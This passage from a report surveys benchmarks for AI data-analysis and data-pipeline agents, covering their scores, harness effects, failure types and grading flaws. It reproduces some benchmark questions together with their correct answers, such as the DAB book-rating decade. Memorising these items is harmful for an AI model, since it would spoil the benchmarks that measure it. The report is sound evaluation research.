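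The result was the Data Agent Benchmark (DAB), which has 104 questions on 17 datasets in four database systems. Company data is confidential, so the researchers took public datasets and damaged them to resemble what interviewees had described. Every question needs at least two databases. In 73% of the questions the agent must match identifiers that the databases write differently, and in 84% it must pull values out of free text. In 62% it needs expertise that isn't in the data. For example, it has to know that a share's volatility should be calculated from prices adjusted for splits and dividends.

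### A question about book ratings

One of the datasets contains Amazon books and their reviews. One question about it is which decade of publication has the highest average rating, counting only decades with at least ten rated books. The correct answer is the 2020s.

The books are in a PostgreSQL database and the reviews are in a separate SQLite database. Neither has a column for the publication date, because the researchers deleted it and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write the date into a free-text column called "details". They also changed the identifiers, so the same book might be "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in the other.

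The agent starts by listing the tables and reading a few rows. It should then be able to plan the rest: get a year from each book's details, group the years into decades, match reviews to books, drop decades with fewer than ten rated books, and average the ratings in those that remain.

A bad plan gives a wrong answer even if the agent carries it out perfectly. In one failed run, the agent averaged the ratings of each book and then averaged those averages within each decade. Suppose a decade has ten books, nine with a single five-star review each and one with 91 reviews that average 4.0. The average of the ten book averages is 4.9, but the average of all 100 ratings is 4.09. Some analysts would defend the agent's method, since it stops one bestseller from deciding the result for a whole decade, but the benchmark accepts only the average over all ratings.

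To extract the years, agents nearly always write a regular expression, a pattern that software searches for in text. A pattern for four digits beginning with 19 or 20 will find most publication years. It will also find "1984" in a book number that starts with 9781984, and so assign a recent book to the 1980s. Ma and colleagues found this kind of mistake in a failed run.

Next the agent has to match the reviews to the books. One SQL query can't easily join tables in two separate database systems, so the agent usually loads both into a Python program. If it forgets to strip the prefixes, it gets no matches at all, which is easy to notice. Partial damage is more dangerous because it is harder to spot. In a dataset of US government contracts, the researchers randomly swapped similar characters, such as 0 and O, separately in each table. A simple join keeps the undamaged rows, drops the others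 without warning, and can still return a plausible total.

Failed runs on the other two book questions contain simpler mistakes. One question asks for children's books that averaged at least 4.5 in reviews since 2020, and an agent fetched only 200 reviews and 500 books, although nobody asked for a limit. The other asks for English-language fiction with a perfect average of 5.0. One agent left out the check for 5.0, and another searched for the word "English" without loading the details column, which lists the language.

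These failures have become uncommon on this dataset. In the main experiment, each of the three agents answered the book questions correctly in about 14 of its 15 attempts. Most of the other datasets were harder.

### Scores on DAB

Ma and colleagues gave each agent five attempts at every question. They tested GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, each the harness made by the model's developer. They ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simpler harness based on ReAct, the usual cycle of thought, action and observation. All three models predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

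| Model and harness | With descriptions and hints | Without hints | Without either | Cost with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 57% | 58% | 55% | $484 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ReAct | 52% | 48% | 47% | $294 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 48% | 50% | 43% | $705 |

These percentages are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. In general, if c of n attempts at a question are correct, then

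pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With five attempts, pass@1 is simply c/5, while pass@5 is 1 if any of the five is correct and 0 otherwise. The researchers average the results within each dataset first, so a dataset with two questions counts as much as one with thirteen.

GPT-5.5 had the best pass@5, with at least one correct answer in five attempts on 70% of the benchmark. It failed all five times on roughly 30%, and on some of the remainder it was right only occasionally. A person who knows the subject might be able to pick the correct answer out of five. A company that sends the report straight to its managers gets one attempt, so the relevant figure is the single-attempt success rate of 57%. Measuring how consistent the agent is would also require pass^k, the chance that all k attempts are correct.

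Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost more than GPT-5.5 but was no more accurate. GPT-5.5 typically wrote one large program that inspected the tables, fetched the data and computed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the same work into many small commands and needed about 30 model calls per question, compared with 16 for GPT-5.5. The researchers think this largely explains the difference in cost.

The table also shows that the extra information made little difference on average. The descriptions list each database's tables and columns, and the hints contain warnings about damaged data and definitions of specialist terms. Removing both lowered no agent's score by more than five points, and two of the three did slightly better without the hints. This is surprising because written definitions helped so much in the tests of semantic layers. One likely reason is that agents can find much of this information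 by exploring the database. Without descriptions or hints, they made three to nine more tool calls per question.

Hints could also do harm, because each one covered a whole dataset and didn't always apply to the question. In one run on customer-service records, an agent had the right answer but then read a hint about damaged identifiers. The damage didn't affect that question, but the agent assumed it had made a mistake and reported a different answer. The averages also combine large effects in opposite directions. Removing the hints lowered GPT-5.5's score from 67% to 27% on music sales but raised it from 20% to 48% on civic projects.

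Knowing about a problem doesn't always help an agent solve it. On the government contracts, Gemini 3.1 Pro made more than twice as many tool calls when it had a hint about the damaged identifiers, but it scored 40% with the hint and 42% without it.

Newer agents have probably passed 57%. According to *Introducing DataBench*, a post by Hex, which sells data-analysis software, recent attempts at DAB score around 85% or more. Hex doesn't say which version these attempts used, and the instructions for EPIC Data Lab's *Data Agent Benchmark* leaderboard describe an earlier edition with 54 questions on 12 datasets. In a separate comparison by Ma and colleagues, also on 54 questions from 12 datasets, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60%, eight points more than on the full set. A score of 85% on the smaller edition would still be a big improvement, but it wouldn't be directly comparable with 57%.

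DABstep, an older benchmark, no longer separates strong agents well. Its roughly 450 questions require an agent to cross-reference one or more documents, and answers are graded by a nearly exact match. Hex reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, can score 89%. Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* has stopped accepting requests to validate new results ahead of a second version of the test. Developers can still post unvalidated scores there, but these deserve less trust.

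### Where the analyses go wrong

To find out why agents fail, two DAB researchers read 30 failed runs on the book questions and defined failure types. GPT-5 then used their definitions to label 196 wrong runs from the main experiment. It attributed 57% to faulty implementation, 31% to a wrong plan and 11% to choosing the wrong data. In the remaining 1%, the agent made no real attempt.

The distinction between planning and implementation errors isn't very reliable. When GPT-5.4 labelled the same runs, it put 44% under implementation and 42% under planning. One researcher checked 30 of GPT-5's labels and agreed exactly with only 20. The definitions also overlap, because the paper counts an average of averages as a bad plan, while GPT-5's instructions list much the same error under faulty implementation. Both models put far fewer runs under choosing the wrong data (11% and 13%), so that result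 is more trustworthy.

This result may not hold in a large data warehouse. Fifteen of DAB's 17 datasets have fewer than ten tables, and in the main experiment the agents had a description of every one. OpenAI's agent has to choose among 70,000 datasets, many of them similar. An agent that rarely picks the wrong table out of six could easily pick the wrong one there.

Bad plans are worrying because agents tend to keep them. *Evals for Data Agents* (Husain, 2026) summarises a talk on DAB by Shankar, one of the benchmark's researchers, who reported that agents often wrote a plan first and followed it even after the data contradicted it. Zhu and colleagues found a similar weakness in Proto-L3 systems. On the churn question, an agent might plan to compare price plans, discover that half the customers who left have no price plan recorded, and carry on with the other half.

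Some of the implementation errors look easier to fix. No agent answered any of the patent questions correctly in the main experiment. The patent dates appear in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and none of the agents' regular expressions covered them all. In a set of cancer records, a pattern for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE" and mislabelled patients.

A language model can easily read these dates, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ever passed text to one for extraction, and only on one dataset of news articles. Ma and colleagues suggest giving agents ready-made extraction tools, including date parsers and language models. Running a language model over every row of a large table would cost much more than using a regular expression, so an agent would also need to judge when the text is messy enough to justify the expense.

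DAB doesn't cover everything a company would want to know before it stops reviewing an agent's work. Its questions only require the agent to read data, so it can't test what happens when an agent deletes duplicates from a shared table. It also leaves out live data from outside services, which the researchers found to be common in the companies they studied.

DAB's marking is also generous, because its scripts check only whether a response contains the complete correct answer. The correct answer to the question about five-star fiction is a list of 15 titles. An agent that listed every book in the database would pass, but its list would be useless to a reader. The researchers accepted this because catching extra wrong statements would require a person or a language model as judge, which would make the test slower or less consistent.

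### How much depends on the harness

*DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark, uses a much stricter rule. The agent must return exactly the table the question requires, and a single missing or extra row or column makes the whole answer wrong. Column headings and order don't affect the score. The KDD Cup, a data-science competition, used DataSpace as the official test for its 2026 contest on data agents.

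For each of the 410 tasks, the agent gets a question and a folder with a median of 20 files. The files are in a mixture of Chinese and English, and include spreadsheets, databases, long documents and sometimes a video. One task asks which investment funds beat the benchmark for their category in 2023 and also triggered an alert for a large fall in value. The rule for the alert is in a video, the benchmarks are in a long PDF, and the daily fund values are in a database. Most files in a folder are irrelevant. For example, every folder contains spreadsheet-style CSV files, but the researchers' own solutions need them in only 58 tasks.

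The team made these folders by converting two text-to-SQL benchmarks, one on finance and one on healthcare. Language models turned some of the tables into long documents, which are probably more regular than a real company's documents. Eleven domain experts reviewed the tasks, and two of them solved each task independently before seeing the reference answer.

The researchers ran two comparisons. In one, they tested different models in their own simple harness, DataSpace-Agent. In the other, they tested one model, MiMo-V2.5, in different harnesses.

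| Model (all in DataSpace-Agent) | Accuracy | Harness (all with MiMo-V2.5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 66.34% | Grok Build | 46.34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.63% | Claude Code | 44.63% |
| Kimi K3 | 53.41% | DataSpace-Agent | 39.27% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 39.27% | Codex | 34.88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.93% | Smolagents | 30.98% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.54% | | |

The six models came out between April and July 2026, so these results also predate the newest ones. Grok 4.5 answered only seven more tasks correctly than GPT-5.6 Sol, too few to rank them with much confidence. Seventy-six of the tasks weren't solved by any model.

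MiMo-V2.5's accuracy varied by 15.36 points, or 63 tasks, when only the harness changed, which is more than the gap between Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3. The choice of model still made a larger difference in these results, with a range of 37.80 points, but a score such as "39% for MiMo-V2.5" is incomplete without the name of the harness.

DAB's 57%, 52% and 48% are likewise scores for pairs of models and harnesses, and Gemini 3.1 Pro might have done better or worse in a harness that Google had built for it. Claude Sonnet 5's 32.93% also doesn't show how well it would do in Claude Code, where most of its users would run it. MiMo-V2.5 scored about five points higher in Claude Code than in DataSpace-Agent, but the gain could be larger or smaller for another model. Codex came fourth with MiMo-V2.5, but it may well suit OpenAI's own models better.

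A company that wants to drop review therefore needs to test the exact combination of model and harness it plans to use, and to test it again after either one is updated. Harnesses change often, and a new version can alter the results even when the model's name stays the same.

Li and colleagues examined 136 of Grok 4.5's failures and found that only three came from choosing the wrong source. In 60, the agent had the result it needed but added or left out columns when it wrote the final table. In another 17, it misunderstood what the table should contain, for instance what each row should represent.

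Whether an extra column should count as a failure depends on how the table will be used. OpenAI's graders allow an extra column, and a manager would barely notice it, but a program written for three columns might stop or read the wrong one. If the test forgave all 60 of those failures, Grok 4.5 would score 81%, which is an upper bound because some of the tables lacked a column the question requested. A better harness could catch many of these mistakes by comparing the table's columns with the request before the agent submits its answer.

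Agents got the values right less often when they had to combine sources. All six models scored 1.8 to 14.0 points lower on tasks that needed more than one type of file, and 9.7 to 19.8 points lower on tasks with joins. The tasks being compared may differ in other ways that affect accuracy, but the pattern fits the trouble agents had with mismatched identifiers in DAB. The subscription company's churn analysis would need both multiple file types and joins, since customers, payments and complaints start out in separate systems.

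### Questions without a single right answer

A manager who asks why customers are leaving may want an explanation rather than a table. DAB excludes questions like "why are my sales going down?" because they have no single stable answer, and DataSpace requires each answer to be a table that software can check. To test open-ended work, a person or a language model usually has to judge whether the conclusion is sound and useful.

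Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round with six models and 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles. Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

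In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

The 65% average covers design, writing and research planning as well as data analysis. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better at clearly defined work, including coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that involve judgement. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

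An analysis can go wrong before any calculation starts. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their limit on text length too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. An analyst could make the same mistake with churn data by reading a drop caused by a broken cancellation form as a rise in customer loyalty.

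The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects and a stricter measure. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports automation rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent's rate was 2.5% when the index launched less than a year earlier.

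A project that meets most of a client's requirements gets no credit if the evaluators judge it worse than the professional's work, so the 15.8% rate doesn't contradict Epoch's much higher average. It is the index's only published rate, and it combines data analysis with architecture, 3D design, animation and audio. Many projects in those other fields depend on operating graphical software, which current agents do poorly and which a churn analysis hardly needs. The rate for data analysis could therefore be much higher, but that can't be confirmed from the index.

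The most detailed results for open-ended data analysis alone come from Hex. Its DataBench has 100 tasks set in a fictional office-supplies company with deliberately messy records, including five columns that could each plausibly mean revenue. Hex tested models including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at several effort levels, which control how much a model reasons before answering. The average score was 75% on direct questions and 66% on open-ended tasks. On ten tasks with an easy answer that was plausible but wrong, the average was 54%. *DAComp* (Lei) reports averages below 40% for open-ended analysis, but it uses different tasks and marking.

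The models handled messy data better than Hex had expected. The fictional company had renamed its "mobile" sales channel without updating old records, so mobile orders seemed to collapse. In 31 of 32 runs, each with a different combination of model and effort level, the agent found the cause and corrected the trend. Hex also had to rewrite five tasks it had meant to be impossible, because Fable 5 kept finding legitimate ways to solve them.

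The models did worse when the numbers were right but didn't support a conclusion. One question asked whether orders shipped in several boxes lead to more support tickets. At its highest effort level, Opus 5 counted correctly, concluded that each extra box caused more tickets, and recommended action. But the warehouse splits orders when stock is scattered or running short. Those conditions also cause delays, which could explain the extra tickets, and the data couldn't separate the two explanations. In another task, Fable 5 recommended merging a hundred customer records even after noting that nothing linked them to the customer registry.

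More reasoning didn't reliably improve the models' answers. In one task, a customer had paid $92,000 for a year and cancelled after four days, and the model had to say when access should end. At medium effort, Opus 5 correctly answered that it should end with the paid year. At maximum effort, it checked all 916 cancellations and found that the system never cut a paid period short, but still offered the cancellation date as a possibility. Fable 5 was the only model that consistently improved with more effort, reaching 85 out of 100.

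These scores warrant caution because Hex sells the software that the test runs on, keeps the tasks private, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, including for its own answers. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. Hex's judge has an easier task because it gets a detailed account of the right answer and the likely mistakes. It gave the same verdict on repeated runs 96% of the time, but those verdicts could still be wrong.

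Hex also found that models rarely questioned a number that looked wrong, whereas human analysts often do. When a person told the models to look again, they were very good at fixing the problem. An agent working without review would need something else to prompt that second look.

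## Building and changing data pipelines

A churn report is produced once, but a data pipeline keeps running. The code an agent writes today will run again tomorrow night on data that nobody has seen yet. Other tables and reports will use its output, so any error in the code will recur every night and spread to them. The source data also change, because the people who run the billing or support system alter that system for their own reasons.

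In the most recent tests of this work, from July to November 2026, the best agents completed 63% to 74% of tasks on a single attempt. Those tests predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so current agents probably do better. The tests also stop when the pipeline first works, so they don't cover most of its lifetime.

### From raw orders to a revenue table

Suppose the subscription company wants a table of its monthly revenue. Each subscription payment starts as an order in the billing system. Every night, a tool such as Airbyte copies the raw orders into the data warehouse, where SQL code transforms them. Engineers call this sequence ELT, for extract, load and transform.

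Many companies handle the transformation with dbt, a tool for building tables in SQL. An engineer writes one file per table, and each file lists the tables it reads from, so dbt can work out the order to build them in. The tables usually form three layers. The staging layer cleans the raw orders, for example by removing test accounts. The core layer applies business rules, such as which orders count as revenue. The last layer holds the finished tables that people use, including monthly revenue.

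In March the company takes 1,000 orders at $20 each, so the core table should show $20,000 in revenue. To record how people paid, the agent building the table also joins the orders to a table of payment attempts. For 100 orders, the first card payment failed and the customer tried again. As with the complaints in the churn example, the join duplicates those orders, so the core table has 1,100 rows and shows March revenue of $22,000.

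Every later figure that adds up those rows is also wrong, even if all the SQL after the core table is correct. The annual total and next year's forecast are too high, and countries where cards often fail look like better markets than they are. The refund rate is too low because it divides refunds by inflated revenue. The average order is still $20, so an analyst who checked only that would see nothing wrong. A nightly automated data test that compares row counts could expose the problem.

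In April the company launches an annual plan for $240 and sells 50 of them. The pipeline counts the whole $12,000 as April revenue, but finance wants it spread over twelve months. The agent changes the core table so that each annual order has twelve rows, one for each month, and the revenue table correctly shows $1,000 a month from these customers. But the marketing team has a table that counts new orders by counting rows in the same core table, and it now reports 50 new annual orders every month, or 600 over the year. Finance never mentioned the marketing table, so to avoid this error the agent would have had to find every table that reads the core table and check what a row must represent for each one to be correct.

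Changes in the billing system can cause just as much trouble. If the billing team renames the "amount" column, the next run fails with an error. If the team keeps the name but starts storing cents instead of dollars, every query still runs, but somebody will notice that reported revenue has risen a hundredfold. Subtler changes are more dangerous. If the team starts marking some paid orders as "settled", a filter that keeps only "paid" orders drops them, and reported revenue falls by a few percent for no visible reason.

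A pipeline must also produce correct data when it is run twice. If a nightly job crashes halfway through adding yesterday's orders and someone restarts it, code that simply adds rows will add some orders again. A test that runs the code only once can't detect this kind of mistake.

### Why correct tables can make a wrong pipeline

DAComp, the December 2025 benchmark whose analysis tasks were described earlier, was presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. Engineering makes up 110 of its 210 tasks. In the 30 design tasks, an agent turns a vague business request into a blueprint specifying the sources, the layers and what each row represents. In the 30 build tasks, it gets a detailed specification and an empty project, and must write about 2,300 lines of code in 37 files. The 50 modify tasks start from a working project and a new requirement, like finance's request about annual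 plans, and involve about 950 lines in 12 files.

Lei scores the build and modify tasks by running the code. The component score evaluates each table separately, using correct versions of its input tables. The cascading failure score uses the agent's own tables and gives a table no credit if any upstream table is wrong. Strict success requires every table to be correct.

In the revenue pipeline with the faulty join, the staging table is correct, the core table is wrong, and the SQL for monthly revenue is correct. If the three tables count equally, the component score is 67%, because the revenue table passes when it gets a correct core table. The cascading score is 33%, because in the real pipeline the revenue table uses the wrong core table and shows managers an incorrect figure of $22,000.

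| Model | Design | Build, by component | Build, cascading | Modify, cascading | Modify, strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.93 | 61.98 | 30.79 | 38.75 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.96 | 55.32 | 27.66 | 23.97 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 51.43 | 54.21 | 23.64 | 27.12 | 12% |

The strict success rates cover eight attempts at each task, so even 20% overstates how often an agent would succeed with only one attempt. GPT-5's overall engineering score of 43.45 and analysis score of 50.84 don't show that it was better at analysis, because the two are marked so differently. The engineering score includes the design tasks, which a language model marks against a list of criteria. GPT-5's average on the build and modify tasks alone would be about 36.

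Agents do worse on whole pipelines than on single tables partly because a pipeline is right only if every table is right. If an agent gets each table right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all n tables right with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.97 and n = 37, roughly the number of tables in a build task, that is about 32%. Real mistakes cluster, so the formula is only a rough guide, but an agent that rarely gets a table wrong can still get most pipelines wrong.

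For GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, calculation errors that a table inherited were about three times as common as errors in its own logic. The largest share of original errors arose in the core layer, where most of the business rules are, and fewer than 20% of tasks were still correct after the last layer. Models also often left out a table that a calculation needed or added an unnecessary one. Medium-sized edits to existing files were harder than large ones. Lei suggests that large edits are often repetitive, while medium ones contain the subtle changes to business logic. The annual-plan change would probably be one of these.

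GPT-5 is now an old model, but the gap remains with GPT-5.5. *StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on the same build tasks and reported a component score of 62.14 and a cascading score of 24.68. On the modify tasks, the cascading score was 16.10. The setup differed from the original, so the lower cascading scores don't mean that GPT-5.5 is worse than GPT-5.

Liao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to stale results. An agent might compute March revenue as $22,000, fix the join, and then reuse the old $22,000 from its notes in a later step. Their system, StateGuard, uses a second language model to record each intermediate result, its version and what it depends on. When something changes, StateGuard warns the agent about results that are no longer valid and can remove them. It raised GPT-5.5's cascading scores to 28.91 on build tasks and 21.05 on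 modify tasks. The component score also rose, to 67.32, so the gap between component and cascading scores stayed about as wide.

### Separating the agent's mistakes from the test's

Lei's agents start with data already in a database. *ELT-Bench* (Jin, Zhu and Kang, 2025) also tests whether an agent can get the data there. Each of its 100 tasks gives the agent connection details, documentation and a description of the tables it should produce. The agent has to configure Airbyte to collect data from sources such as PostgreSQL databases, web services and plain files, load everything into Snowflake, and write the dbt transformations. Together, the tasks include 835 source tables and 203 target tables.

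In the first *ELT-Bench* results, from April 2025, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and produced only 3.9% of the target tables correctly. It averaged 89.3 steps and $4.30 per pipeline. The later journal version, by Jin, Zhu and Kang, reported a best result of 11.3%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a different harness, OpenHands.

In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in March 2026 with the same harness, SWE-Agent, but replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of tasks with all the data loaded rose from 37% to 96%, and the share of correct target tables rose from 1% to 22.66%. Loading from these sources is therefore close to solved, but transformation still failed more than three times out of four.

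They then investigated whether those failures were real. In 81 tasks, the agent's tables didn't match the reference answers, with 660 mismatched columns in total. Claude Opus 4.5 looked for the cause of each mismatch, and a data engineer reviewed every diagnosis. The agent was at fault in 67% of the columns and the benchmark in 33%.

Faulty SQL logic, such as a wrong formula, accounted for 33.5% of all mismatches. The wrong type of join accounted for another 23.8%, often by losing rows rather than duplicating them. For instance, if the subscription company joins its orders to its refunds and keeps only the matches, every order without a refund disappears.

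Most of the benchmark's faults came from overly rigid marking. One column asked for a country's "GNP growth rate", and the agent lost the mark for Aruba because it wrote 0.0441 while the reference answer gave the same rate as a percentage, 4.41. Other descriptions were ambiguous, such as "the 2010 season" in football, where a season spans two calendar years. A few reference answers made no sense. One column was supposed to identify posts by a website's most influential user, but the answers matched only users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked 306th.

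Zanoli and colleagues corrected the marking and removed 30 columns whose reference answers they couldn't justify. Three data engineers had written their own queries for those columns, and on average any two agreed only 57.8% of the time. They kept the ambiguous descriptions, since real requests are ambiguous too. After these changes, the same agent got 32.51% of the tables right.

Of the 81 failed tasks, 82.7% contained at least one benchmark fault, but only 12 had no other fault. In the other 69, the agent had made at least one mistake, so most of the pipelines would have failed even with a perfect benchmark. Some of the "benchmark faults" would also matter in practice. If the agent gave Aruba's economic growth as a fraction, a dashboard that expects percentages would show 0.04% instead of about 4%, and without a reviewer, nobody would ask which format the finance department wanted.

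### Tasks rebuilt from production code

ELT-Bench uses one set of tools, but large companies often run several. *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes 100 tasks across five engines, the systems that execute data code. Four engines process stored data in batches, and the fifth, Flink, processes events as they arrive. The researchers, most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, started from production code written by professional engineers.

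The code was available, but the original requests and data were not. A language model inferred what each program was for and invented input tables. Experts then deliberately broke the program and ran both versions on those tables. If the results matched, the tables had failed to reveal the error and the model had to revise them. For the revenue table, an expert might remove the step that deletes duplicate orders. The broken version would still give the right total unless the test data contained a duplicate.

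Scripts written for each task mark the agent's work by fixed rules. In most tasks the score is

score = 0.7 × output + 0.3 × process

where output covers the correctness of the resulting tables. Process covers whether the agent explored the data, worked efficiently and checked its results. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest average, 74.9 out of 100. That isn't a success rate. Under this formula, an agent could score 74.9 with a flawless process and an output worth only 64%, or with a perfect output and a process worth 16%. Claude Opus 4.8's 74.3 consisted of 52.1 points for output and 22.2 for process. A company that wants correct revenue figures would care much more about the first number.

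No model led on every engine:

| Engine | Tasks | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MySQL | 20 | GPT-5.5 | 88.8 |
| FlinkSQL | 20 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.0 |
| PySpark | 20 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.8 |
| PrestoSQL/Trino | 12 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.7 |
| HiveSQL | 28 | GPT-5.5 | 69.8 |

Each engine had few tasks and each task was run only once, so a model's small lead could easily be luck. The differences between engines are more convincing, since all 16 models scored above 74 on MySQL and none reached 70 on HiveSQL, so a company should test agents on the engine it uses.

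Using more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) didn't lead to better work either. Gemini 3.5 Flash used about 974,000 per task and scored 73.3, while GPT-5.5 used about 300,000 and scored slightly higher. All the models ran in Tencent's CodeBuddy harness, so these figures might differ in another one.

Of the 1,600 runs, 292 scored below 50. Of those, 102 were silent errors, which an unattended pipeline would pass on. Another 79 runs, 22 of them by GLM 5.2, hit the time limit and scored zero. GLM 5.2 ranked eleventh overall with 68.8 but averaged 82.1 on the runs it finished, the highest of any model. That average probably overstates its ability, since the tasks it didn't finish may well have been the hardest.

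Meng and colleagues also repeated the tasks with four of the models. Tencent's own Hy3 solved 75.5% of the tasks at least once in three runs but only 49.0% in all three. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with a gap of about eight points between the two rates.

### Current results on dbt projects

Success rates are easier to interpret when a task counts as a success only if everything works. Snowflake's *data-eng-bench*, released in July 2026, uses that rule. Its 103 tasks use one fictional retailer's data warehouse, which has 579 source tables. The agent builds new tables, such as a churn analysis or a marketing report, in 84 tasks and repairs a broken one in 19. Each task has 10 to 50 hidden checks of the results, including whether the pipeline gives the same answer when it runs again.

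| Model | Harness | pass@1 | pass^3 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Snowflake CoCo | 73.8% | 64.1% | $0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 69.6% | 60.2% | $2.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snowflake CoCo | 64.1% | 55.3% | $0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 60.5% | 49.5% | $0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Snowflake CoCo | 56.6% | 40.8% | $0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 56.6% | 40.8% | $1.53 |

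Snowflake makes CoCo, the harness with the best results, and helped write the benchmark, so CoCo's lead of about four points with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol deserves some suspicion. The general level of the scores is more believable. In November, *EnvOpt* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reported 63.5% for Opus 5 in Claude Code and 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on 73 of the same tasks. Some of the researchers work at Bespoke Labs, which built the benchmark with Snowflake, so they aren't fully independent, but they weren't trying to promote either harness.

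The main aim was to make agents cheaper to run by reorganising what they had to search. Another agent prepared a small database that recorded where each table was and which program wrote to it. This halved Opus 5's costs, from $434 to $216, but barely changed its success rate (63.0%). Apparently Opus 5 could already find the right tables without the database, at greater expense, and failed for other reasons.

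The preparation also introduced a bug. In the first round, the agent doing the reorganising wrote a tool that split SQL code at every semicolon, including those inside quoted text, which corrupted some queries. The agents using the tool couldn't tell, so they blamed their own work and spent effort rebuilding it. The bug wasn't discovered until the fifth round. It mainly wasted money, but a similar bug would do much more harm in a pipeline where the corrupted queries still ran.

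Scores on ADE-bench, an older dbt benchmark, have risen quickly. In January, *Introducing ADE-bench* (Chubb, 2026) reported that GPT-5.1 in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed 56% of tasks. By April, *DinoAI v3.0* (Mitra, 2026) reported that an agent made and sold by the data software company Paradime had solved 38 of 43 tasks, or 88%. The agent passed 254 of 258 checks, over 98%, but still failed five tasks because a single wrong detail is enough to spoil a pipeline.

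Benn Stancil, who created ADE-bench with support from dbt Labs, found that the wording of a request often mattered more than the type of problem. In *Building a better data agent benchmark*, he writes that agents are good at finding faults in code but have more trouble with faults in the data, such as a few impossibly high values. When a request was vague, they often fixed the right problem but also changed other things. In a shared project, each extra change could break a table that somebody else relies on.

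### What happens after the first run

None of these benchmarks leaves a pipeline running for months. The data-eng-bench checks catch code that duplicates orders on a second run, but the retailer's source tables don't change between runs. The modify tasks in DAComp come closer, but they tell the agent that a requirement has changed. When the billing team starts marking orders as "settled", the agent may get no request at all. Someone has to notice that revenue looks odd and trace the cause, and an agent that can build the table may not be able to do that unprompted.

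The published costs also cover only building a pipeline, not running it. Suppose Opus 5 writes the revenue pipeline for $0.76, but its code reprocesses every order since the company began, at $20 a night. A version that handled only new and changed orders might cost $2 a night. The difference over a year is $6,570, far more than the agent's fee. Both versions would pass a test that checks only the table's contents. The cheaper one is harder to get right, though, because an order from 31 March may not arrive until 2 April, and code that loads only the previous day's orders would miss it.

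A different person or agent will eventually have to change the pipeline, and they'll need to know why it counts annual plans the way it does. DataClawEval gives marks for exploring and checking, but not for writing code that someone else can follow. If the only explanation was in the first agent's conversation history, the next agent may merge the twelve rows back into one to simplify the code, and finance will again see $12,000 of revenue in April. A company could reduce this risk by testing changes on a copy of the warehouse first, but it would still need a written description of what the revenue table is supposed to show.

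## Checking results and measuring reliability

Silent errors are the main obstacle to unreviewed data work because neither the agent nor anyone else is alerted that something needs fixing. The revenue pipeline with the faulty join, for example, finishes on time every night but reports $22,000 for a month in which customers paid $20,000. If it had crashed, someone would have fixed it the next morning. If every mistake produced an error message, an agent could keep trying until the messages stopped, or pass the problems it couldn't fix to a person.

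Most failures in data analysis appear to be silent. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 zero-scoring runs across three benchmarks by DS-STAR, an agent that already checks and revises its own plans. In 405 of the runs (70%), DS-STAR delivered a wrong answer that looked normal. One task required two top-five rankings side by side. DS-STAR merged them without a rule for pairing the rows, so it matched every row in one ranking with every row in the other, producing a tidy table of 25 rows.

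Retrying doesn't get rid of these errors. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions with data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. Each setup had 90 runs, and an answer passed only if its dataset, filters, values, unit and form were all correct.

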